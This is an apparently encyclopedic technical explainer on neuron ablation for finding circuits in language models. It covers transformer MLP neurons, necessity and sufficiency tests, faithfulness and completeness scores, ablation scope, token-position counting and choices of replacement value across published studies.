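# Neuron ablation for finding circuits in neural networks

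## Neurons, circuits and what it means to ablate them

Neuron ablation is a method for locating the part of a neural network that produces a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on an input, overrides the activity of chosen neurons, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. If the behaviour fails without a small set of neurons and persists when only that set is left intact, the set is a good candidate for the part that produces it. Researchers call such a set a circuit. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks, currently mostly language models, into steps a person can follow.

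### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It uses the last vector to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token: $p_t = e^{z_t} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$.

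The vector that runs up through the stack at each position is the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, because every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. For layer $i$:

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m^{(i)}$ the output of its MLP block ("multilayer perceptron", which some papers call a "feed-forward network"). The MLP block takes its input from the stream after the attention output has been added. Since each step only adds, the final vector is a sum of contributions, and an experimenter can remove one of them. This changes the input to later blocks and therefore their outputs, so an ablation measures a unit's direct contribution together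 with all its effects through later blocks.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and the block's output is the sum of theirs. If $x$ stacks the stream vectors of all positions, one head computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + \text{mask}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A\,(xW_V)\,W_O$$

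The $W$ matrices hold learned weights and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the head's internal width. Each row of $A$ shows how strongly one position draws on each of the others, and the mask blocks later tokens. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the same equations and, as most writers do, omits a rescaling step called layer normalisation.

The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector $x$ by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every resulting number, which gives a hidden layer $h$, typically about four times as long as the stream vector. A second matrix, the down-projection $W_{\text{out}}$, brings the result back to the width of the stream:

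$$h = \sigma(xW_{\text{in}}), \qquad m = hW_{\text{out}} = \sum_j h_j v_j$$

where $v_j$ is row $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gave this sum a reading that stuck. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ is a key, a pattern to match against the input, and $v_j$ is the value that the block adds to the stream in proportion to the match. Many recent models use a gated version in which $h$ is the product of two projections, but the sum on the right stays the same.

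From here on, a neuron is one number $h_j$ in that hidden layer, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Some comparisons have instead treated the numbers in the block's output $m$ as neurons, and work on image models often uses "unit" for something larger. The reason for choosing $h_j$ is mathematical. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with the matrices that connect to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so a single coordinate of the stream has no special standing. The hidden layer can't be rotated this way because $\sigma$ acts on each number separately.

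Ablating neuron $j$ means replacing $h_j$ during the forward pass with a value $\tilde h_j$ that doesn't carry the neuron's usual information about the input. This changes the block's output by $(\tilde h_j - h_j)\,v_j$. The replacement value can be zero, an average, or something more elaborate.

A component is a whole attention head or MLP block, which is larger than a neuron. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied language models with two to four billion parameters. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

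### Removing the circuit, and removing everything else

A circuit is a subset of the network's units, sometimes with the connections between them, that a researcher considers responsible for a behaviour. Its complement is every other candidate unit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use "circuit" operationally to mean any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. When they repeated an automated search on the same task, they found circuits with different connections that carried out the same computation, so they warn against treating one discovered circuit as *the* circuit.

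Subject-verb agreement is a convenient example. A competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent", a counterfactual input that differs only in the number of the noun. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used pairs like this to search for the neurons responsible in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Suppose such a search yields a candidate circuit of 100 neurons.

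One experiment removes the circuit. The researcher runs "The parents" through the model with those 100 neurons ablated and the rest working normally. If "are" loses its lead, the circuit is necessary for the behaviour. The other experiment keeps the circuit and ablates its whole complement, hundreds of thousands of neurons at once. If "are" still leads, the circuit is sufficient. In the notation of causal inference, the model $M$ reduced to circuit $C$ is

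$$C(x) = M\big(x;\ \mathrm{do}(h_j = \tilde h_j)\ \text{for every } j \notin C\big)$$

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes, as opposed to one that the network computed.

The two experiments can give different results. If a model has two separate groups of neurons that can each produce "are" without the other, each group is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other still works when one is removed. If the model instead needs several groups working in sequence to produce "are", each group is necessary but not sufficient on its own.

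### Putting numbers on the result

Scoring a circuit requires a measure of how well the model performs on a given run. The most common measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, here $z_{\text{are}} - z_{\text{is}}$. Under softmax, the ratio of the two probabilities is $e$ raised to the logit difference, so a difference of 0 means the two answers are equally probable, and a difference of 4.0 means that "are" is about 55 times as probable as "is".

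The main alternative is the KL divergence, which compares the original model's whole distribution $P$ over next tokens with the ablated model's distribution $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the original and ablated models' output distributions are identical. Suppose the original model gives "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" 0.1, and an ablation halves both and moves the remaining 0.5 to "went". The logit difference between "are" and "is" stays the same because their ratio is still nine to one, but the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.69. However, any change to the distribution makes KL divergence positive, even one that makes the right answer more likely, so a positive value doesn't always mean the ablation did damage.

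Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks and models, so researchers rescale them. Let $m(\cdot)$ now stand for the average logit difference over a set of test prompts, $\varnothing$ for the model with every eligible unit ablated, and $\overline{C}$ for the model with only the circuit ablated. Arora and colleagues define

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

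Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the same formula for faithfulness. An ideal circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. The second name is easy to misread, because a *low* completeness score is the good one: it means that little of the behaviour is left once the circuit is gone. With invented numbers for the agreement task:

| Run | Logit difference | Odds of "are" over "is" |
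|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 55 to 1 |
| Everything ablated | 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Circuit only (complement ablated) | 3.3 | 27 to 1 |
| Circuit removed | 0.9 | 2.5 to 1 |

Faithfulness is $(3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 0.80$, and completeness is $(0.9 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 0.11$. The circuit accounts for most of the behaviour, and the rest of the model produces little of it without the circuit.

Subtracting the baseline keeps a circuit from being credited with what the rest of the model does. "Everything ablated" covers only the units that were eligible for the circuit, so in a search over neurons the attention heads keep running, and they may push the output towards "are" on their own. If the baseline in the example were 3.0 instead of 0.5, a circuit that reached 3.3 would have a faithfulness of only 0.30. Without the subtraction, the same circuit would score 3.3/4.0, or 0.83, and an empty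 circuit would score 0.75.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) scores circuits by the probability of the target word, so this happens when the neurons outside the circuit on balance suppress the answer and ablating them helps. Faithfulness alone is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the model needs the circuit. In the same paper's tests on 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories, with 20 neurons per circuit, 14 of the 16 reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but removing the circuit cut the target's probability to a fifth or less for only 11. For some prompts, a handful of neurons reproduced the prediction, but the model could still make most of it without them, which suggests redundant pathways. Arora and colleagues got clearer results on subject-verb agreement, with close to perfect scores on both measures using about 200 neurons.

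### From lesions to language models

The logic of ablation is much older than neural networks. In the 1820s the physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and recorded which abilities they lost, and in 1861 Paul Broca linked a patient's loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. Such lesion studies give evidence about whether a brain region is necessary for an ability, but not whether it is sufficient, because nobody can destroy the rest of the brain and check whether that region still supports the ability.

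*ApproxBrain* (2026) removes simulated neurons from models built on connectomes, which are maps of an animal's neural wiring. In one nerve-cord model with 2,488 neurons, the search for neurons to remove had to keep 72 (two seed neurons and 70 motor neurons). It removed the other 2,416 with little loss, but did no better than random removal, because the 72 protected neurons alone reproduced 0.949 of the intact response. Passing a sufficiency test in this way does not locate a circuit.

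*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) was an influential early use of ablation to test how much artificial networks depend on their units in general. The team fixed more and more of an image classifier's units at zero, in random order, and measured accuracy as they went. A unit was a single neuron in simple networks and a whole feature map, the grid of activations from one filter, in convolutional ones. Networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels lost accuracy much sooner than networks trained on true labels. The team also found that a unit's selectivity for one class of image poorly predicted how much damage its removal caused. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in networks for the CIFAR-10 image set.

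That second result depended partly on the choice of metric. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) broke accuracy down by class and found single units that mattered a good deal for particular classes but barely affected overall accuracy. A unit can look dispensable because the overall score averages the cases that need it with those that don't.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) moved from general robustness to a specific behaviour in a language model, indirect object identification (IOI). Each input is an unfinished sentence with two names, one of them repeated, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once, and the usual score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

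GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, averages 3.56 on that score. Wang and colleagues traced backwards from the output by hand and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that a name is a duplicate, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, they replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about who is repeated. The circuit's score was within 0.46 of the full model's, or 87% of it with no baseline subtracted.

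"Interpretability in the Wild" left the MLP blocks intact throughout, so the IOI circuit contains no neurons. The model still needs the MLPs, since it could no longer do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first were knocked out.

Their completeness test required that, for *every* subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ from the circuit and removing $K$ from the whole model should leave similar logit differences. This is stricter than the normalised score, which covers only the case where $K$ is the entire circuit. Random subsets gave small gaps, but a greedy search found some with gaps as large as 3.09, nearly the size of the original logit difference. When the team knocked out the heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their role.

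### The choices in an ablation scheme

Behind each of these results stands a series of decisions that the experimenter had to make before seeing any outcome:

- which units the experiment can remove, and what stays intact;
- what value replaces an ablated activation;
- how to rank the units, so as to decide which go first;
- how many to keep in each test (the retention level);
- how to score what is left.

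| Choice | Morcos and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Single neurons or whole feature maps | Attention heads at given token positions | MLP neurons at given token positions |
| Replacement value | Zero | Mean over sentences with three unrelated names | Mean over a dataset |
| Ranking | Random order | By hand, tracing back from the output | Attribution scores computed from gradients |
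| Number kept | From all units down to none | One circuit of 26 heads | Many circuit sizes |
| Score | Accuracy | Logit difference | Faithfulness and completeness, from the logit difference |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) further classifies ablations by whether they remove a unit or cut a single connection between two units, whether they apply at every token position or only at selected ones, and whether they destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a run on a counterfactual input. No two of the seven published studies it compares on these terms used the same method.

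## Which units are removed and which parts of the network stay intact

A circuit can contain only units that the experimenter considered removing, which is why the IOI circuit contains no neurons. A figure such as "200 neurons" also depends on which of the model's activations are treated as neurons, how much of the network could be ablated, and whether a neuron that acts at two token positions is counted once or twice.

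### Hidden activations and output coordinates

In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP block has a hidden layer $h$ of 14,336 numbers and an output $m$ of 4,096. Either set could serve as the units of a circuit.

The coordinates of $m$ are arbitrary, since they are coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special standing. In symbols, let $R$ be any rotation matrix, so that $RR^\top = I$. Multiply $W_{\text{out}}$ by $R$, do the same to every other matrix that writes to the residual stream, and put $R^\top$ in front of every matrix $W$ that reads from it. Each later block then receives

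$$(mR)(R^\top W) = mW,$$

which is what it received before. (The fixed scales in the normalisation step first have to be folded into the neighbouring matrices.) A list of "important output coordinates" for the original model would therefore be wrong for the rotated one.

Because of the nonlinearity, we can't rotate $h$ freely without changing what the network computes. For example, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns the inputs $(1, -1)$ to two neurons into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead. The result depends on the basis in which ReLU is applied, and Elhage and colleagues call such a basis privileged. A privileged basis encourages useful distinctions to line up with individual neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

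The choice of unit also affects how many units an experimenter has to keep. Neuron $j$ adds $h_j v_j$ to the stream, and $v_j$ is usually spread over most of the 4,096 output coordinates. Preserving that contribution requires keeping one unit if the units are hidden activations, but may require keeping thousands if they are output coordinates. Each output coordinate also includes contributions from every other neuron in the layer.

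### Neurons against sparse autoencoder features

Much circuit research has avoided neurons altogether, in the belief that they are too many and too hard to interpret. An influential comparison came from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, who set neurons against features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is an extra network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

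$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

The $d_i$ are learned directions, or features, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input. The constant $b$ is a learned offset, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training penalises the error and the total size of the $f_i$, and the size penalty pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as $x$ has coordinates. To ablate a feature, the experimenter overrides its $f_i$ and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged.

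On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, fewer than 100 of these feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But Marks and colleagues counted any single coordinate of the model's internal vectors as a neuron, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. They took their units from attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and didn't test hidden activations.

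Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and added $h$ to the candidates. They used the same four kinds of agreement task:

| Task | Example prompt | Correct verb | Word that changes in the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | parents |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | managers |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | athlete |
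| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | secretaries |

Each task had 300 pairs of original and counterfactual prompts for finding the circuit and 40 other pairs for testing it. For each kind of unit and at many circuit sizes, the team kept the units with the highest attribution scores and mean-ablated the rest. The kinds of unit were the raw coordinates of $h$, $m$, the attention outputs and the residual stream, and SAE features for each of these except $h$.

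Their first runs used integrated gradients, the attribution method from the Pythia study. Circuits of hidden activations $h$ were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, even though $h$ has 3.5 times as many units. Circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. That gap closed when the team switched to RelP, a gradient method that needs one backward pass instead of the ten they used for integrated gradients. The RelP runs produced the near-perfect circuits of about 200 neurons.

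The hundredfold difference between $h$ and $m$ is unusually clean evidence that the choice of units matters, because the two searches start from the same fully ablated model, end at the same intact one, and differ only in the units used in between. The starting points match because $W_{\text{out}}$ is linear, so setting every number in $h$ to its mean produces the same block output as setting every number in $m$ to its mean. The attribution scores suggest why the results differ. Scores for hidden activations had more extreme values, so a few top units carried more of the total. They were also spread over the model's depth, whereas the top-scoring coordinates of $m$ were mostly in the last two layers.

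The match with SAE features is harder to judge because the counts don't measure the same thing. An SAE's error $\varepsilon$ is a vector of 4,096 numbers, but it entered the circuit as a single node whenever its score was high enough. Marks and colleagues had already warned that error nodes can't be fairly compared with neurons, and when they removed the residual stream's errors from their own circuits, performance dropped severely. Counting each error as one node makes SAE circuits look smaller than they are, yet neurons still matched them. Using neurons also avoids having to train an SAE for each part of each model.

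The counts of 200 neurons in Llama and 1,500 in Pythia are not directly comparable. Llama has over 100 times as many parameters and uses gated MLPs, which Arora and colleagues suggest may let a model hold more features without making its activations less sparse. The Pythia experiment also allowed ablation of the residual stream, so a circuit had to keep enough of the stream to carry information to later layers, whereas a search over $h$ leaves the stream and the attention heads intact.

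Hidden activations ($h$) also gave smaller circuits than MLP outputs ($m$) in several variations. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, their circuits were again about 100 times smaller, and the 9B version showed the same pattern. Neurons remained competitive with SAE features in both models, and in the 2B model a dictionary four times as wide made little difference to the size of SAE circuits. Because ordinary text rarely comes with a matching counterfactual, the team also tested unpaired data. They found the circuit from the original prompts alone, using zero as the reference point for attribution, and scored it as before. Hidden activations still needed far fewer units than the other raw coordinates. In an appendix, the unpaired tests gave the same ordering with zero ablation in place of mean ablation.

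A circuit looks much less compact when it also includes the connections between neurons. Cutting a connection stops a neuron from influencing one other neuron but leaves the rest of its influence in place. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 top-scoring neurons, which gave up to 500,000 candidate connections per prompt, and needed roughly 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness.

Their longest case study concerns questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which a model might answer by going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They used 50 such questions and the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high attribution scores. Using automatically written descriptions of what each neuron responds to, the team picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups labeled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a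 capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found the same six groups in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs.

To test the groups, the team multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a constant between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", at least one constant changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The rest of the network kept running, so the experiment shows that these neurons influence the answer, but not whether they could produce it alone.

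### How much of the network the experiment covers

The scope of an ablation is the set of units that the experimenter allows it to remove. For Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits, the scope is every MLP neuron in the model, and the ablation leaves attention intact. Other neuron studies have used a wider scope or a much narrower one.

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) ablated every attention head and MLP block outside a circuit in protein models, then most of the neurons in the remaining blocks. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether Llama 3 8B uses the same neurons for a sum written in symbols, as a word problem or as Python code, and ablated neurons only in layer 16 and above. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and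 colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons that recur across millions of prompts, and tested each group only at the last token in selected layers.

| Study | What the sufficiency test ablates | What keeps running regardless | What "sufficient" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomerants and colleagues | All heads, MLP blocks and neurons outside the circuit | Nothing beyond the circuit except the fixed plumbing (embeddings, residual stream) | The circuit can do the task by itself |
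| Arora and colleagues | All MLP neurons outside the circuit | All attention heads | The circuit can do the MLPs' share of the task |
| Naganna and colleagues | MLP neurons outside the circuit, from layer 16 up | All attention heads and the 16 lower layers | The circuit can finish a calculation that the rest has prepared |
| Shilov and colleagues | Other MLP neurons in chosen layers, at the last token | All other layers, all earlier positions and all attention heads | The group can stand in for those layers' MLPs at that one position |

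A little set notation shows how much the scope matters. Let $U$ be all the units in the network, $S$ the scope and $C$ the circuit inside it. The sufficiency test ablates $S \setminus C$, the part of the scope that lies outside the circuit, so what keeps running is

$$C \cup (U \setminus S).$$

A narrow test of a small circuit is therefore the same experiment as a whole-network test of a much larger circuit. In the arithmetic study, the larger circuit contains the neurons under study plus all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3 8B and all 229,376 neurons in its lower 16 layers.

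Sufficiency is usually easier to attain when the ablation has a narrower scope, because the ablation does less damage and the untouched parts may supply much of the answer. Sometimes a wider ablation makes sufficiency easier to attain, because it may also remove units that suppress the correct answer.

Naganna and colleagues claim sufficiency only "within the late-layer MLPs". For addition and subtraction, about 100 to 500 neurons per layer (0.7% to 3.5% of each layer) brought faithfulness close to that of the full model. Separate evidence supported their choice of layers. They trained linear classifiers to predict the numerical answer from the residual stream at the last token, and in all three formats accuracy first passed 50% at layer 19. If the answer forms that late, it makes sense to look for the neurons responsible in the upper half of the model.

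Their scoring is more of a problem, because its zero point doesn't match the scope. Their score for a run is the correct answer's logit divided by the largest logit. For the baseline, they ablated *all* attention heads and *all* MLP neurons, although the circuit test touches only late neurons. With invented numbers, suppose the full model scores 1.0, the fully ablated model 0.2, and the model with only its late MLP neurons ablated 0.6. An empty circuit would then have a faithfulness of

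$$\frac{0.6 - 0.2}{1.0 - 0.2} = 0.5$$

without containing a single neuron. A circuit that reached 0.9 would get 0.88, but only 0.75 if the baseline were the 0.6 that the intact parts achieve without it. The comparison with random neurons makes up for much of this. Random sets of the same size benefit from the same intact heads and lower layers, and the arithmetic neurons consistently did better than they did.

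When an experiment ablates neurons in only a few layers, those layers may contribute nothing to the prediction. Ablating every neuron in them would then leave the prediction unchanged, so any group of their neurons would count as sufficient. Shilov and colleagues guard against this with an extra test they call layer necessity. Ablating all the MLP neurons in the chosen layers, including the group, must change the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of at least 0.7. Keeping the group while ablating the rest must then hold the divergence to 0.2 or less.

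One of their groups has six neurons in six layers of Llama 3.1 8B and promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Ablating all 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers gave a median KL divergence of 3.15, so the layers matter. Keeping only the six neurons intact reduced it to 0.053. This is strong evidence that few other neurons in those layers are needed at that position, but it doesn't show that the six can produce the behaviour by themselves, because the 372,736 neurons in the other 26 layers were running normally.

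Strictly, the experiment kept ten neurons. Shilov and colleagues exempt "always on" neurons, which are among the most important for more than a fifth of all prompts, and four of these are in the six layers. Arora and colleagues also found such neurons in their case studies and removed 12 from their circuits by hand, because neurons that are active everywhere are little help in explaining a particular task. Three of the four exempted neurons are among those 12. Leaving these neurons active during an ablation makes them part of the circuit being tested, whereas omitting them from a circuit diagram only simplifies the diagram.

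An ablation study can also leave a network's earliest layers intact. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 on, which exempts the first two of Pythia-70M's six layers. Units in the earliest layers often respond to specific words, and some words in the test prompts didn't appear in the prompts used to find the circuit. Without the exemption, a circuit could have failed just because the test prompts included a new word, such as "secretaries".

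The test for necessity depends less on these choices. It removes the circuit's units and leaves the rest of the network running, whether the scope is one layer or the whole model. The scope affects the score only through the baseline used to scale it.

### One neuron at several token positions

An MLP neuron has a separate activation at each token, so a six-token prompt gives six activations per neuron. Arora and colleagues count each activation as a separate unit, so their 200 "neurons" are pairs of a neuron and a position. In a 500-unit circuit for prompts like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12,056 of layer 19 appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars", and counts three times. The 18 entries for "secretaries" and "near" in their list of top units come from only 15 different neurons.

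This prompt occupies six positions, including the marker that opens the text. A circuit of 200 neuron-position pairs could therefore involve as few as 34 distinct neurons or as many as 200. Naganna and colleagues instead count whole neurons, each of which keeps its activation at every position, so 200 of their neurons would preserve 1,200 activations on a six-token prompt. Readers have to convert one count into the other before comparing circuit sizes.

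Counting a neuron separately at each token position keeps two stages of the computation distinct. At "secretaries" and "near", the agreement circuit consists largely of middle-layer neurons that track whether the noun is plural. At "cars", where the model has to choose the verb, the top units are mostly late-layer neurons that track the verb's form.

It works only if a given position plays the same role in every prompt, though. Marks and colleagues keep positions apart for prompts built from a template. For ordinary text they add up each unit's effects over all positions and then average over examples, so each unit enters the circuit once. The sum can mislead, as these invented attribution scores show:

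| Unit | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 9 |
| B | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Unit A has the strongest effects of the three units, but its positive and negative effects cancel, so a plain sum ranks it last. Summing absolute values prevents the cancellation but still ranks B, which has a small effect everywhere, above C, which has one important effect in one place.

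*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) measured both effects on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using edges (connections between components) as units. Summing signed scores over positions instead of absolute scores changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Taking the largest absolute value instead of the sum of absolute values changed 17.5%. Repeating a single method on different subsets of the data changed less than 4%, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences.

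They then built circuits by choosing separately whether to include each edge at each position. One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 41. The position-aware circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, since a position-blind circuit that includes an edge has to include it at every position.

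To handle prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans. For example, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another are both labelled "subject". They add up the scores within each span and treat it as one position. A language model can write and apply the labels. When it was also told which tokens mattered most to the model under study, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human-written labels. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, which rules out much natural text.

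Some searches still make one decision per edge for all positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues used this approach, so they couldn't tell whether different groups of inputs use the same edge at different positions. As a check, they recomputed attribution scores position by position in five models. The score profiles of different input groups had a cosine similarity of 0.949 to 0.982, where 1 means identical up to scale, compared with 0.948 to 0.987 when scores were summed over positions. Positions seem to have made little difference there, but signed scores cancel when summed, so comparing the two ranges can't distinguish a change in edges from a change in positions.

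Shilov and colleagues work only at the last token, which avoids the counting problem because each neuron has a single activation there. But the search then misses whatever neurons do earlier in the prompt. In "2+5=", for example, some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 where they appear, and attention may carry the results to the equals sign, where other neurons add them. In that case, a search at the last token can find only the neurons that do the adding.

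## What value replaces an ablated neuron

The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value as well as the original one. Suppose a neuron's activation is close to 5 on every English sentence, so it carries no information about which sentence the model is reading. Setting it to 0 still gives the later blocks an input they never receive on English text, and the model may get worse for that reason alone.

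Researchers use seven main kinds of replacement value $\tilde h_j$. In this table, $x$ is the current input, $D$ is a specified dataset, $x'$ is an input drawn at random from $D$, and $\pi(x)$ is the counterfactual input paired with $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ compares the ablated model's output with the original model's, usually by KL divergence.

| Replacement | $\tilde h_j$ | What it deletes | What it leaves |
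|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Everything, including the neuron's usual level | Nothing |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}[h_j(x')]$ | Differences between inputs in $D$ | The average level on $D$ |
| Resampled | $h_j(x')$ | The connection to $x$ | A natural value that belongs to another input |
| Counterfactual | $h_j(\pi(x))$ | Whatever differs between $x$ and $\pi(x)$ | Whatever they share |
| Noise | $h_j(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon \sim N(0, s^2)$ | Differences that are small compared with $s$ | A blurred copy of the original |
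| Optimal constant | $\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}(M(x; h_j{=}a),\, M(x))$ | Differences between inputs in $D$ | A fixed level chosen to do the least damage |
| Peak | Midpoint of the fullest bin in a histogram of $h_j$ over $D$ | Differences between inputs in $D$ | The most common level |

### Zero, mean and peak

Any activation splits into an average and a deviation from it, $h_j(x) = \mu_j + \delta_j(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, notes that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_j$. Similarly, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) write in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that zero-ablating a component is equivalent to deleting it from the network, while mean-ablating it is equivalent to replacing it with a constant bias.

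For neurons, this simplifies the sufficiency test. If the experimenter keeps circuit $C$ and sets every other neuron in a layer to a constant, the block's output becomes

$$m = \sum_{j \in C} h_j v_j + b, \qquad b = \sum_{j \notin C} \tilde h_j v_j.$$

Thousands of replacement values affect the model only through the single vector $b$. Zero ablation sets $b$ to zero, mean ablation sets it to the average contribution of the ablated neurons, and fitting optimal constants amounts to fitting $b$.

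The choice between zero and mean ablation changes which neurons a circuit has to include. In a task with only Python prompts, a neuron that responds to Python code has about the same activation on every prompt. Mean ablation preserves that activation, so the circuit doesn't have to include the neuron. Under zero ablation it does, along with any other neurons that the task needs but whose activations don't vary between prompts.

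The mean therefore depends on $D$. If every subject in $D$ were plural, the average activation of a number-sensitive neuron would still be its plural value, and mean ablation would remove nothing relevant to agreement. The mean can also preserve smaller amounts of information in ways that are easy to miss. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) computes a separate mean for each token position, but pools the later positions because the mean at the last position of the longest prompt would otherwise be that prompt's own activation.

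Zero and mean ablation disagree more when neurons' mean activations are further from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy losses from the two methods. In five of the models, including Llama and Mistral, mean activations were close to zero and the losses correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where many means were well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

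Zero remains common, even though Li and Subramani call it an arbitrary value for the model and repeated their main experiments with means. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) used zero for neurons in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, because results varied more with mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero partly because mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Neither reason shows that zero is more accurate. Part of a large and stable effect may come from removing the mean $\mu_j$, which carries no information about the input.

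An early comparison is consistent with that worry. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to make GPT-2's text less toxic by cutting connections between its components. They needed to cut 12 connections with zero ablation and 84 with mean ablation for a similar reduction in toxicity, though they used slightly different settings in the two searches for connections to cut.

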